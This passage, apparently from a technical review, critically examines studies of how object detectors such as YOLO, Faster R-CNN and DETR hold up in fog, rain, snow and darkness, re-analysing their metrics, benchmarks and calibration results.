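Suppose a detector finds a car in a dashcam picture. The program adds fog at a strength of 2.5%, runs the detector again and compares the two results. As long as they match, it raises the strength to 5%, then 7.5%, and so on. If the detector first labels the car a truck at 57.5%, the search stops and the picture's FFC is 0.575. If two other pictures fail at 0.300 and 0.850, the AFFC of the three is also 0.575.

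Pettersen and Zhu ran this search on 100 pictures, 60 from dashcams and 40 from COCO, for seven conditions and four detectors. The table gives the AFFC in per cent:

| Condition | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 70.0 | 61.1 | 59.0 | 54.2 |
| Rain | 62.1 | 40.2 | 39.4 | 40.4 |
| Snow | 36.5 | 15.1 | 19.3 | 12.5 |
| Shadow | 51.2 | 19.5 | 20.2 | 10.4 |
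| Sun flare | 84.4 | 52.7 | 50.4 | 54.5 |
| Brightening | 100.0 | 25.0 | 24.0 | 16.5 |
| Darkening | 98.8 | 90.5 | 88.6 | 88.5 |
| All seven | 71.9 | 43.5 | 43.0 | 39.6 |

Faster R-CNN came first in every condition, but its lead in bad weather was smaller than the overall figure suggests. Brightening alone accounts for more than a third of its advantage over YOLOv11s, and in fog it was only 9 points ahead. Both YOLO models were also the small "s" versions, and Patel and colleagues had found that small YOLO models lose far more in fog than large ones. In the artificial haze of Tran-Le and colleagues, large YOLO models kept a larger share of their score than Faster R-CNN. The AFFC result is therefore weak evidence that two-stage detectors in general handle bad weather better.

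Detectron2's last place is hard to interpret because Detectron2 is a software library containing several detectors, including versions of Faster R-CNN, and the paper does not name the one it tested. The two YOLO versions differ by half a point overall. In fog they differ by 2 points, but the FFC has a standard deviation of over 26 points across pictures, so 100 pictures are too few to show which version is better.

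The definition also misses many errors that matter on a road. It compares the detector's output with its output on the clear picture rather than with human labels, so a detector that consistently mistakes a van for a bus counts as robust. Pettersen and Zhu kept only the best-recognised object in each picture, which will often be a large, nearby car, so a distant pedestrian can disappear from the detector's output without changing the coefficient.

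The weather software also made the scores harder to interpret. All four detectors lost confidence sharply when snow went from 0 to 2.5%, then partly recovered as the snow got heavier. A search that stops at the first failure records 2.5% for any picture in which the detector loses the object at this step, even if it finds the object again at 20%. In rain, confidence fell abruptly at strengths of about 40% and 60%. Three of the four rain scores are close to 40% and the other is 62%, so the scores may mostly reflect where the software's effect jumps.

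Darkening hardly affected any of the detectors until the image was 90 to 95% dark. Pettersen and Zhu infer from this that the models can work at night, but their software only lowers the brightness and leaves out the noise of a real night image.

Pettersen and Zhu also suggest that a car should not rely on Faster R-CNN in fog above 70%, the average strength at which it first fails. That limit is much too high to be safe, because the detector fails on many pictures well before the average. The standard deviation was 18 points, so if the failures follow a bell curve, the detector fails on about one picture in six before the fog reaches 52%. A manufacturer would need to know the strength at which it fails on the first few per cent of pictures. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that a safe threshold may have to account for the spread.

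A second experiment shows how much the AFFC depends on the task. Oxford Brookes University's autonomous racing team uses models based on YOLOv5s to find the coloured cones beside a track. On 100 track pictures, the team's model without bad-weather training had an AFFC of 83.9%, nearly twice the 43.0% of the standard YOLOv5s on the driving and COCO pictures. Training on artificial weather raised it to 89.6%, and further rounds of training did not improve it. In snow, the extra training lowered the AFFC from 72.4% to 69.7% at best.

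### Drones in controlled fog

Airports and other sensitive sites use ground-based cameras to spot intruding drones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) measured how quickly such a system fails as fog thickens. The study used Anti-UAV300, a collection of videos in which a camera on a rotating turret follows a drone, and added fog at ten levels to the 91 test videos. The drones and their ground-truth bounding boxes were the same at every level.

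The detector was YOLOv5m, a medium-sized YOLO model. One version trained only on clear frames and a second on an equal mix of clear and foggy frames, with all other settings the same. Each version went through training three times from different random starting points, and the scores are averages. The "contrast" column follows from the fog formula in the study and gives the transmission at the centre of a frame:

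| β | Contrast left at the centre | mAP50, clear training | mAP50, fog training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 100% | 0.956 | 0.938 |
| 0.05 | 11% | 0.819 | 0.915 |
| 0.07 | 4.7% | 0.503 | 0.882 |
| 0.09 | 1.9% | 0.229 | 0.829 |
| 0.12 | 0.5% | 0.082 | 0.566 |
| 0.14 | 0.2% | 0.048 | 0.237 |

The detector trained on clear images lost 95% of its mAP50 between clear sky and the thickest fog. It still accurately located the drones it detected, with an average IoU of about 0.75 at every fog level. Its mAP50 fell because its confidence dropped until it reported almost no drones. Recall fell from 0.919 in clear sky to 0.382 at β = 0.07 and 0.010 at β = 0.14.

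The values of β look alarming beside those for road fog, where 0.02 per metre already means a visibility of 150 m. Read in the same unit, 0.05 would mean 60 m and 0.14 about 21 m. But β only has a unit of "per metre" if the distance d is in metres, and the drone videos do not record distance. Levy Birkental and colleagues calculated d from each pixel's position in the frame instead:

d = √(longer side of the frame in pixels) − 0.04 · ρ

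Here ρ is the pixel's distance from the centre of the frame, also in pixels. In a frame of 1920 × 1080 pixels, d is about 44 at the centre and falls to zero in the corners. The fog is therefore thickest in the middle of the picture, where the turret operator keeps the drone, however far away the drone really is. The paper describes this as a rule for degrading images, not a model of real depth.

Transmission is a safer basis for comparison. At the centre of the frame, the lightest drone fog leaves 11% of the contrast, the same as road fog with β = 0.02 leaves at 110 m. The thickest drone fog leaves 0.2%. Ordinary image files store brightness in 256 steps, so this fog reduces even the difference between pure black and pure white to about half a step. No detector could find a drone at the exact centre, because the file effectively no longer contains it.

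The first step in fog density goes from β = 0 to 0.05, and each later step adds 0.01. Levy Birkental and colleagues describe the loss as "front-loaded" because the lightest fog caused the largest single drop, but per unit of β, the steepest decline came between 0.05 and 0.08. The first step lowered mAP50 by 0.137, and the second, a fifth as large, lowered it by 0.140. The test has no levels between 0 and 0.05, so it cannot show where the decline begins.

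### What training on fog recovered

Fog training helped most in the middle of the range. At β = 0.09, the fifth of the ten levels, it raised mAP50 from 0.229 to 0.829, recovering 83% of what the clear-trained detector had lost. Both detectors were tested on the same images, so at least that share of the loss came from domain shift. In the thickest fog, training recovered only 21% of the loss. This is consistent with lighter fog mainly making the drone look unfamiliar and the heaviest fog removing it from the image.

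In exchange, the detector lost some accuracy in clear weather. Its mAP50-95 fell from 0.567 to 0.515, or about 9%, while its mAP50 fell only from 0.956 to 0.938. Most of the loss is therefore at the stricter IoU thresholds, which suggests that its boxes fit less tightly. For an airport that has to detect drones in fog, the gain seems to outweigh this loss.

The gain in real fog would probably be smaller. The training images contained the same ten fog levels as the test images, made with the same formula, a practice that the rules of COCO-C forbid. The fog equation also makes the task easier than it would be outdoors, because it multiplies the whole clear photograph by t, which dims the camera's noise along with the drone. A real camera adds its noise after the light has passed through the fog. At β = 0.09, a dark drone near the centre may differ from the sky by only two brightness steps.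 A network can learn to notice that difference in a smooth artificial sky, but real noise could hide it.

Testing at several fog levels also shows a difference between small and large drones that almost disappears in the thickest fog. In tests by Levy Birkental and colleagues, the lightest fog reduced mAP50-95 by 52% for drones under 50 pixels, 36% for medium ones and 24% for those of 90 pixels or more. Real fog would probably widen this gap, because a drone that looks small is usually farther away and so has more fog in front of it. By the thickest level, all sizes had lost between 96% and 98%, so the team rejected its hypothesis that fog harms detection of small drones most.

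### The comparison with rain and blur

The study compares its fog tests with an earlier drone benchmark, *Impact of Adverse Weather and Image Distortions on Vision-Based UAV Detection* (Munir, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024). That benchmark tested YOLOv5, YOLOv8, YOLO-NAS, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet in artificial rain, noise and motion blur. Its best detector lost 50.62 points of mAP in torrential rain, 52.40 in heavy noise and 77.0 in heavy motion blur. Adding these effects to the training images raised YOLOv5's mAP by 35.4 points in severe rain, 39.3 in noise and 44.9 in blur.

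Levy Birkental and colleagues quote slightly different drops for YOLOv5m in that benchmark, from 95.6 to 47.9 in torrential rain and to 21.9 in heavy blur. The drop in blur is 73.7 points, or 77.1%, so the "77.0 points" in the original may be a percentage.

The results do not support the researchers' general conclusion that thick fog harms drone detection more than even the most extreme rain or blur. The two benchmarks use different drones, backgrounds and training images, and the researchers chose where each severity scale ends. If the fog scale had stopped at β = 0.05, the loss would have been 14% and rain would have looked far worse than fog. The training results are more useful to compare, since detectors in both benchmarks regained much of their accuracy after training on images with the same artificial effect.

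### A stop sign in a driving simulator

Weather and occlusion often occur together, and a test that varies only fog cannot show whether one worsens the effect of the other. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology varied both in CARLA, a driving simulator that renders what a car's camera would see. Their simulated car approached a stop sign at 30 miles per hour (48 km/h).

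The first set of tests varied cloud, rain and fog independently, each at 0, 33 or 67% of the simulator's maximum. It also used three sun heights, the lowest 10 degrees below the horizon, and three compass directions for the sun. For each combination, the sign was either in plain view or in one of three arrangements with an ambulance or fire engine, for a total of 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used the full range of weather and added trees, bushes, poles, pedestrians and altered stop signs.

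Five detectors looked at every image: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR and the faster transformer RT-DETR. All had learned from COCO, and none received extra training for the simulator. The researchers averaged the five confidence scores for "stop sign", counting any score below 0.20 as zero, and used the standard deviation of the five as a measure of disagreement. To pass, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance of the sign, and then stay there. They calculated that distance from the speed s in km/h, the reaction time r in seconds and the friction f of the road:

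stopping distance = s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f)

With a reaction time of one second and a dry road (f = 0.75), the formula gives just under 26 m, and the tests used 25.55 m.

With no bad weather and nothing in the way, the detectors passed comfortably. Fog and a low sun did the most damage across the first set, and YOLOv8's confidence declined as fog increased whether or not a vehicle hid the sign. Vassilev and colleagues describe some of the failures in detail:

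| Scenario | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it reaches 0.75 for good |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance, clear day | about 0 | 13.5 m |
| Ambulance, heavy rain, night | about 0 | 12.5 m |
| Ambulance, heavy rain, day | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Ambulance, cloud, rain and fog, night | about 0 | 11–12 m |
| Tree, heaviest rain, 57% fog, low sun | 0.70 | about 8 m |
| Altered sign, clear day | 0.40 | about 8 m |
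| Altered sign, 71% fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

Vassilev and colleagues argue that conditions compound one another, but in the ambulance cases the ambulance caused most of the delay in recognition. It delayed recognition to 13.5 m in perfect weather, and adding rain, fog and darkness delayed it by about another 2 m, which the car covers in 0.15 seconds. The altered sign gives better evidence of a combined effect, because dense fog and a low sun cut the confidence at the stopping distance from 0.40 to almost nothing. The team had every combination of 972 settings available and could have calculated how much more harm fog does at night than by day, but they present selected cases and charts of pairs of conditions instead.

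The detector's confidence did not always rise as the car got closer. At night in heavy rain, it reached 0.68 at 16.5 m, fell to 0.55 at 13.5 m and then recovered. A car that began to brake at the first detection might release the brakes a moment later. An mAP score would not show this drop because it treats every image separately.

The pass mark is strict because a miss by one detector can fail a scenario. If four detectors report the sign with a confidence of 0.90 and the fifth misses it, the average is 0.72 and the scenario fails, although a car running any of the four would have seen the sign. The pass mark is lenient in rain because the stopping distance stayed at 25.55 m. By the researchers' formula, a car needs about 51 m to stop on a wet road with a friction of 0.25, so it could pass the test in heavy rain and still run past the sign. Disagreement between the detectors is also a poor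 guide by itself, since it is lowest when all five miss the sign.

Two drives in a real car, with a person standing in front of a stop sign, produced the same kinds of failure as the simulator. At 25 miles per hour, the average confidence stayed near zero until the car was inside its stopping distance of 19 m. At 10 miles per hour, it dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 about 10 m from the sign, then recovered. The drives support the simulator's results on occlusion, but they did not include fog and so did not test whether the simulated fog is realistic. Vassilev and colleagues note that CARLA simplifies weather and omits the motion blur a real camera would record at speed.

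### Does "level 3 fog" mean the same thing in two papers?

A sweep compares detectors fairly when they are all tested on the same images, and it shows whether they fail gradually or suddenly. Ranking the conditions is much harder. On average, YOLOv11s first failed at 15% snow and 61% fog, but the two percentages refer to unrelated software settings, so they don't show that snow is four times as dangerous. Pettersen and Zhu say that comparing conditions would first require matching fog strength to visibility and rain strength to millimetres per hour.

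Two fog scales are no easier to compare, even when both use the symbol β. The drone study took its formula and its ten levels from Agarwal, Birman and Hadar (2024), *WARLearn*, who applied them to PASCAL pictures. Because the formula depends on the size of the picture, the same level produces different fog in the two studies. PASCAL pictures are mostly about 500 pixels on the longer side, so d is 22 at the centre instead of 44. The third fog level in several tests therefore looks like this:

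| Images | Third fog level | Distance used | Contrast left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy Cityscapes | β = 0.02 per metre | metres | 37% at 50 m, 14% at 100 m |
| PASCAL with the ten-level formula | β = 0.07, no unit | position in the picture | about 21% at the centre |
| Drone videos with the same formula | β = 0.07, no unit | position in the picture | about 5% at the centre |
| CARLA, first set | 67% of maximum | simulated distance | not stated |
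| COCO-C | level 3 of 5 | none | varies at random |

This may explain why the two studies disagree. Agarwal and colleagues reported stable accuracy from β = 0.05 to 0.14, while the drone detector's accuracy collapsed over the same range. Levy Birkental and colleagues attribute the difference to the task, since a drone against an empty sky has little contrast to begin with. But the drone frames also had much thicker fog. At β = 0.14, the formula leaves about 4% of the contrast at the centre of a PASCAL picture and 0.2% at the centre of a drone frame.

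COCO and PASCAL pictures come without distances, so *FogGuard* (2024) uses MiDaS, a neural network, to estimate depth from a single picture and adds more fog to objects that look farther away. *D-YOLO a robust framework for object detection in adverse weather conditions* (2024) adds fog with β between 0.07 and 0.12 to its own images, but also tests on Foggy Cityscapes, where β usually goes no higher than 0.02.

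Researchers could avoid most of this confusion by reporting the transmission at each object. A rough conversion is possible for the drone study. As a check, its researchers also spread the fog evenly by giving every pixel the average d, which is about 20 by the formula. At β = 0.05, this uniform fog leaves 36% of the contrast, and the clear-trained detector kept 87% of its mAP50-95 on clear images. At β = 0.14, the fog leaves 6% of the contrast, and the detector kept 20%. Road fog with a visibility of 150 m reduces contrast by the same amounts at about 50 m and 140 m.

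## Tests on photographs taken in real bad weather and at night

Photographs taken in real bad weather avoid the flaws of simulated weather, but they also show different streets and vehicles from the clear-weather photographs, and sometimes come from a different camera. Researchers have handled this problem in different ways, and their results disagree, especially about fog.

### The main collections

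BDD100K provides many of the clear-weather training images in this field. It has one labelled frame from each of 100,000 driving videos filmed in the United States, and most frames show clear weather. *ACDC* (2021) found fog, night, rain or snow in only 1,346 of the 10,000 BDD100K images that have a class label for every pixel. It therefore introduced a new collection from Swiss roads, with about 1,000 photographs in each of the four conditions. Each photograph is paired with one of the same place in clear conditions.

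DAWN consists of traffic pictures from the web, and RTTS shows hazy Chinese streets. ExDark, short for "Exclusively Dark", contains low-light pictures taken indoors and outdoors. *XWOD* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the newest collection, adds floods, tornadoes and wildfires to the usual kinds of weather.

| Collection | Images | Conditions | Object classes | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 100,000 | all weather, day and night, mostly clear | 10 | boxes, weather and time tags |
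| ACDC | 4,006 adverse, 4,006 clear | fog, rain, snow, night | 8 | object outlines, convertible to boxes |
| DAWN | 1,000 | fog, rain, snow, sandstorm | 6 | 7,845 boxes |
| RTTS | 4,322 | haze | 5 | boxes |
| ExDark | 7,363 | ten kinds of low light | 12 | boxes, lighting tags |
| XWOD | 10,010 | rain, snow, fog, haze or dust, flood, tornado, wildfire | 6 | 42,924 boxes |

The labels give the condition but not the visibility in metres or the amount of light. "Fog" in ACDC may therefore differ from "fog" in XWOD as much as two fog levels differ in artificial tests.

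### Five detectors trained on clear days

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of detectors in unfamiliar weather. The researchers trained five detectors to find cars, buses, trucks and people, using 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K. They then ran the detectors, unchanged, on 3,563 other clear BDD100K images and 3,134 images from ACDC. This is a source-only test because the training images included no fog, rain, snow or darkness.

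The table gives the mAP50 multiplied by 100, with the relative change from the clear score in brackets. The changes are calculated from the paper's scores for each class. The retained share, which Mahin and colleagues call the Weather Robustness Index, is the average of the four adverse scores divided by the clear score.

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
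| YOLOv8n (small) | 60.2 | 60.8 (+1%) | 42.5 (−29%) | 46.1 (−24%) | 25.6 (−58%) | 73% |
| YOLOv8m (medium) | 67.0 | 66.9 (0%) | 50.5 (−25%) | 51.4 (−23%) | 31.6 (−53%) | 75% |
| YOLO11m (medium) | 68.2 | 68.8 (+1%) | 51.7 (−24%) | 51.6 (−24%) | 31.7 (−54%) | 75% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 60.0 (+7%) | 45.2 (−19%) | 47.0 (−16%) | 27.8 (−50%) | 80% |
| DETR | 27.9 | 27.1 (−3%) | 18.1 (−35%) | 21.1 (−24%) | 10.4 (−63%) | 69% |

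Every detector lost at least half of its score at night. Rain lowered scores by 19 to 35%, snow by 16 to 24%, and fog by at most 3%. Faster R-CNN kept the largest share of its clear-weather score, but both medium YOLO models scored higher in all four conditions. Mahin and colleagues trained each detector only once, so the difference between the shares kept by YOLOv8m (74.8%) and YOLO11m (74.7%) is not meaningful.

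The paper itself reports no gains in fog, because its formula replaces every negative drop with zero:

Drop = max(0, (clear mAP − adverse mAP) / clear mAP × 100)

Faster R-CNN's score rose from 55.9 to 60.0 in fog, but the paper gives its drop as 0.00% because the formula counts any gain as zero loss. Fog does not make cars easier to see, so the 7% gain suggests that the foggy photographs are easier than the clear ones in some other way. Reporting gains as zero hides this problem with the comparison. It may also explain why the conclusion says that detectors consistently got worse in all adverse conditions, although three of the five improved in fog.

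### What 79 buses and trucks do to the night score

The headline figure for night is a drop of 50 to 63%. In mAP, a rare class counts as much as a common one. ACDC's night images contain 2,000 cars but only 22 trucks. YOLO11m's scores for each class were:

| Class | Objects at night | Clear AP50 | Night AP50 | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2,000 | 83.1 | 65.2 | 22% |
| Person | 829 | 63.9 | 41.8 | 35% |
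| Bus | 57 | 62.3 | 13.9 | 78% |
| Truck | 22 | 63.4 | 5.7 | 91% |

The four-class mean falls from 68.2 to 31.7, which is the reported drop of 53.6%. For cars and people alone, the calculation is:

clear: (83.14 + 63.86) / 2 = 73.50

night: (65.17 + 41.78) / 2 = 53.48

relative drop: (73.50 − 53.48) / 73.50 = 27%

Buses and trucks make up under 3% of the objects at night but account for 73% of the fall in the mean. If YOLO11m had scored as well on the 22 trucks at night as it did on trucks in snow, the mean would have fallen by 41% instead of 54%.

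Leaving out buses and trucks changes the other conditions as well:

| YOLO11m, change from clear | All four classes | Cars and people |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | +1% | −5% |
| Rain | −24% | −14% |
| Snow | −24% | −4% |
| Night | −54% | −27% |

Night is still the worst condition by a wide margin, so Mahin and colleagues' main conclusion still holds. Snow now looks about as mild as fog, but fog no longer looks harmless. The gain in fog came from buses and trucks, and the foggy images contained only 23 buses. Scores for people fell by 9 to 13%, depending on the detector.

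The detectors are also much closer together when only cars and people are counted. YOLO11m and Faster R-CNN both retained 88% of their clear scores on average across the four conditions, so most of Faster R-CNN's apparent advantage in robustness comes from the two rarest classes. DETR is still last, but it retained 83% rather than 69%. The paper rates a retained share of 80 to 89% as "moderately robust", and all five detectors would get that rating by this calculation.

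Missed trucks still matter despite the two-class figure, because a car that fails to detect a truck at night can kill its passengers. The evidence that these detectors miss trucks is fairly good. YOLO11m found 5 of 22 trucks at night, a recall of 0.227. Given the small sample, the true share is probably between 10% and 43%, well below the 59% it found on clear days. That range treats the 22 trucks as separate cases, although some may be the same vehicle in successive photographs. The test supports the claim that truck detection gets much worse at night, but it cannot show whether the loss is 50% or 90%.

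Earlier comparisons of day and night within a single collection, with no change of country, had similar results for common road users. At night, YOLOv3 lost 38 to 47% of its daytime score in tests by Mirza and colleagues, and Faster R-CNN lost 28% in tests by Michaelis and colleagues.

### A different country and a different camera

In the test by Mahin and colleagues, the clear images come from many dashboard cameras on American roads, while the adverse images come from a single camera on Swiss roads. If a detector was less accurate on the adverse images, the cause may have been the weather, the Swiss vehicles, the camera's colours or its mounting angle.

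The results for buses suggest that weather is not the whole explanation. YOLO11m's score for buses fell by 52% in rain and 58% in snow, while its score for cars fell by 6% in rain and rose slightly in snow. A bus is larger than a car, so rain should not hide it more. The detector may have learned what American buses look like and failed to recognise Swiss ones, or labelled them as trucks. The fog results do not fit this explanation, because the detector scored better on buses in fog than on buses in clear American scenes, but there were only 23 buses in fog, too few to settle the matter.

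The clear test images are also more crowded than the foggy ones, with about 11 labelled cars each compared with about 4. Crowded scenes contain more small and partly hidden cars, which are hard to detect in any weather. The clear baseline may therefore be lower than it would have been on the Swiss roads, which would make the loss in fog look too small. The 490 foggy images also contain 401 trucks, while the 487 night images contain only 22, so the photographers probably drove on different kinds of road or at different hours.

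ACDC already has most of the data needed for a fairer comparison. Each adverse photograph has a partner taken at the same place in clear conditions, and the extended version of *ACDC*, which Mahin and colleagues cite, has labels for 1,503 of these clear photographs. Running the same five detectors on them would have separated the effect of the weather from that of the country and the camera. If YOLO11m scored 60 on the clear Swiss images, its loss at night would be 47% (from 60 to 31.7), and the rest of the fall from 68.2 would be due to the change of collection. If it scored 75, the loss would be 58%, and the published figure would be too low. The partner photographs were taken at a different time, so the traffic differs, but the roads and the camera are the same.

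The study also reports 1,661 rain images, more than the original ACDC set contains. ACDC has about 1,000 photographs in each condition, and about 500 of these have public labels. The study's 490 foggy, 496 snowy and 487 night images are consistent with the labelled count, allowing for a few that contain none of the four classes. The extra rain images could be duplicates, images from other conditions or some of the clear partner photographs. The paper does not explain them, so the rain results are the least reliable of the four.

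### Why fog looks harmless in one test and disastrous in another

Artificial fog can greatly reduce detection scores. Mirza and colleagues added fog to KITTI, a set of clear-weather driving scenes from Germany, using its distance measurements to make far objects fade more than near ones. YOLOv3's mAP50 fell from 77.5 to 34.2, a drop of 56%, and its score for pedestrians fell from 67.3 to 23.1. In the drone videos of Levy Birkental and colleagues, the thickest fog lowered the score by 95%. Both results seem to contradict the loss of only 0 to 3% on real foggy photographs.

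Much of the difference probably comes from how thick the fog was. Fog can mean any visibility under 1 km, and an example picture in the KITTI test has only 20 m. ACDC does not record visibility, but someone had to drive through the fog to take its pictures, so the thickest fog is probably rare in them.

Detection also depends on an object's distance and background. Most cars that a driver has to react to are close and fill many pixels. Their dark windows, tyres and lamps give them strong contrast, and they can lose much of it before a detector misses them. A distant drone is a few dark pixels against an empty sky, so the network has no other features to use once that difference in brightness fades.

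The labels on real photographs may hide part of the loss in accuracy. Software that adds fog to a clear photograph keeps all the original boxes, so a detector loses points for missing a car that the fog has erased, even though no camera-based detector could find it. A person labelling a real foggy photograph cannot draw a box around a car they cannot see. Chen and colleagues told their annotators to label only objects they could confidently identify and to leave out heavily obscured silhouettes. ACDC's annotators could consult the clear partner photograph, which helps with roads and buildings but does not show a car that passed by only on the foggy day. Tests on real photographs therefore leave out some objects that a driver would still need to avoid.

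Other results on the ACDC photographs show that fog does reduce accuracy. ACDC's creators mainly tested semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. The score is the IoU between the predicted and true area of each class, averaged over 19 classes. HRNet, a segmentation network trained on clear images from Cityscapes, scored 80.4 on Cityscapes and 38.4 on ACDC's foggy images. Part of that gap comes from the change of camera and roads. But all five networks trained on Cityscapes did worse in fog than in rain, the opposite of what Mahin and colleagues found for detectors.

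Fog reduced accuracy most for small objects. The segmentation network DeepLabv3+, trained separately for each condition, had an IoU of 53.5 for people in fog, compared with 67.4 at night, 70.8 in rain and 78.2 in snow. For bicycles it was 40.1 in fog and 49.8 at night. *ACDC* attributes the low scores in fog to lost contrast combined with the few pixels that distant people and bicycles cover. All five detectors also lost more accuracy in fog on people than on cars, though the effect was milder.

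XWOD provides a second set of real foggy photographs. Chen and colleagues trained YOLO11m on all seven of XWOD's conditions, and it scored an mAP50 of 60.5 on rain but only 23.5 on fog. In fog, the detector found 22% of the objects, although two-thirds of the boxes it reported were correct.

Like the ACDC results for trucks, that score depends partly on very few examples. XWOD has 306 foggy images, which contain only about nine motorcycles and four bicycles according to the published class shares. About 70 of those images would be in the test set, with two or three motorcycles and perhaps a single bicycle, yet these two classes can account for a third of the fog score. Scores on cars and people alone would be far more informative.

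Light or moderate fog seems to make nearby cars only a little harder to detect, but it affects the detection of people more. Thick fog can make either impossible to see. None of these results gives a single figure for how much fog harms detection. To measure this, researchers would need to report visibility and the distance to each object, and to include objects that the camera cannot see but that show up in lidar or a clear photograph.

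### Trained on one bad-weather collection, tested on others

Chen and colleagues also tested how well training on XWOD carries over to other collections. They trained six YOLO models on it and ran them on three collections they had not trained on, which researchers call zero-shot testing. Two were DAWN and RTTS. The third, WEDGE, contains 3,360 pictures of bad weather made by an image generator. The table compares mAP50 with results that other researchers had published:

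| Test collection | Published baseline | Lowest of six XWOD-trained models | Highest of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTTS | 40.4 | 54.6 | 63.0 |
| DAWN | 32.8 | 50.6 | 59.9 |
| WEDGE | 45.4 | 53.9 | 61.1 |

YOLOv8m had the highest score on all three. Even the lowest score in each row is well above the published baseline, so the result does not depend on choosing the best model after the test. But the baselines come from different detectors, such as a Faster R-CNN for WEDGE, with different training data and scoring rules. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and present the scores as evidence that XWOD is useful for training, not as a controlled comparison.

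A simple control would have been to train the same YOLOv8m on an equal number of clear traffic images and test it on the same three collections. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from training on bad-weather images and how much from using a newer detector. The benchmark's design includes a harder test, in which a detector trains on six kinds of weather and is scored on the seventh. This is closer to driving in conditions that a car's developers did not anticipate.

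On XWOD's own test images, newer versions of YOLO were no better than older ones. The best YOLOv8 model had an mAP50 of 54.7, the best YOLO11 model 53.8 and the best YOLO26 model 54.0. Medium-sized models scored 5 to 7 points higher than the smallest ones, but extra-large models were not noticeably better than medium ones. These results agree with the tests on corrupted COCO images.

Chen and colleagues infer that varied training data matters more than model size. They compared models of different sizes and versions trained on the same images, which supports the claim that size has a limited effect but does not test the effect of more varied data.

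### Can a car trust the confidence scores?

A driving system uses a detector's confidence scores to decide which boxes to act on. Calibration is the agreement between those scores and how often the detector is right. If a well-calibrated detector outputs 200 boxes with a confidence of about 0.8, about 160 of them should be correct.

Mahin and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error (ECE). The scorer sorts the boxes into bins by confidence and calculates two numbers for each bin, the average confidence and the share of boxes that are correct. The ECE is the average gap between the two, with each bin weighted by its number of boxes:

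ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of boxes in bin m and N is the total number of boxes. A box counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with the true box is above 0.50. If 140 of the 200 boxes above were correct instead of 160, the gap in that bin would be 0.10.

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
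| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 |

All three YOLO models had a lower calibration error in every adverse condition than on clear days, even at night, when they lost more than half of their mAP. Mahin and colleagues conclude that the models' confidence scores stay reliable in bad weather. That would be valuable, because a car could slow down whenever its detector became unsure, but the calibration results are suspiciously good.

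The way ECE is calculated could produce this result. YOLO software normally keeps boxes with a confidence as low as 0.001 when it calculates mAP. Nearly all of these low-confidence boxes are wrong, but a wrong box with a confidence near zero counts as almost perfectly calibrated. Suppose a detector outputs 950 boxes with an average confidence of 0.005, all wrong, and 50 boxes with a confidence of 0.80, half of them wrong. The ECE is 0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.30, or about 0.02, even though half of the confident boxes are false alarms. The YOLO models scored roughly the same.

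The paper does not state which boxes it included, so the gap between YOLO and the other detectors may come from different cut-offs. Comparing each detector's own results across conditions is safer. The errors of Faster R-CNN and DETR rose in all four conditions, by up to 41% for Faster R-CNN in rain, so bad weather probably made their confidence scores less trustworthy.

ECE also leaves out objects that the detector misses, because they have no box and no confidence score. A detector that reports nothing in thick fog therefore has no calibration error. To find out whether the scores are reliable enough for use in a car, researchers would need to calculate the error only for boxes above the car's confidence cut-off and report the miss rate alongside it.

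### DETR, and gains beyond clear accuracy

DETR keeps the smallest share of its clear-weather score and has the worst calibration in the study, and Mahin and colleagues describe it as especially vulnerable to changes in weather. But it scored only 28 in clear weather, against 56 to 68 for the other four detectors. On COCO, DETR is about as accurate as Faster R-CNN, so something seems to have gone wrong in training.

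All five detectors were trained for 100 passes over the data with a learning rate of 0.001. The learning rate sets how far each training step changes the network. Carion and colleagues, who designed DETR, used at most a tenth of that rate and trained for at least 300 passes. DETR's scores for people on clear days also look odd. Its precision was 0.338 and its recall 0.550. A detector with those values must have an AP of at least their product, 0.186, and DETR's was 0.187. Apparently its most confident boxes were hardly more likely to be right than the others. The study therefore shows how a poorly trained DETR copes with weather, and a well-trained one may cope differently.

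*COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is a better test of transformers and better for comparing detectors whose scores on clear images differ. Mao, Chen and colleagues collected 6,782 images from the web with the same 80 classes as COCO and tested more than 100 detectors on them. One subset of 961 images shows rain, snow and fog. The other five subsets consist of paintings, cartoons, sketches, tattoos and handmade objects such as toys.

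Their question was whether newer detectors had become more robust or had simply become better at everything. They plotted the COCO-O score of 11 well-known detectors against the COCO score and fitted a straight line with a slope of 0.45. On this line, every extra point on COCO brings 0.45 points on the unfamiliar images. Effective robustness is the difference between a detector's actual COCO-O score and the score that the line predicts:

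effective robustness = COCO-O mAP − 0.45 × COCO mAP

A Faster R-CNN with the common ResNet-50 backbone scores 37.4 on COCO, so the line predicts 16.8 on COCO-O. It scored 16.4, for an effective robustness of −0.4. Switching to a newer transformer backbone, PVTv2-B2, raised its COCO score by 8.2 points and its COCO-O score by 8.5, more than twice the 3.7-point COCO-O gain that the line predicts.

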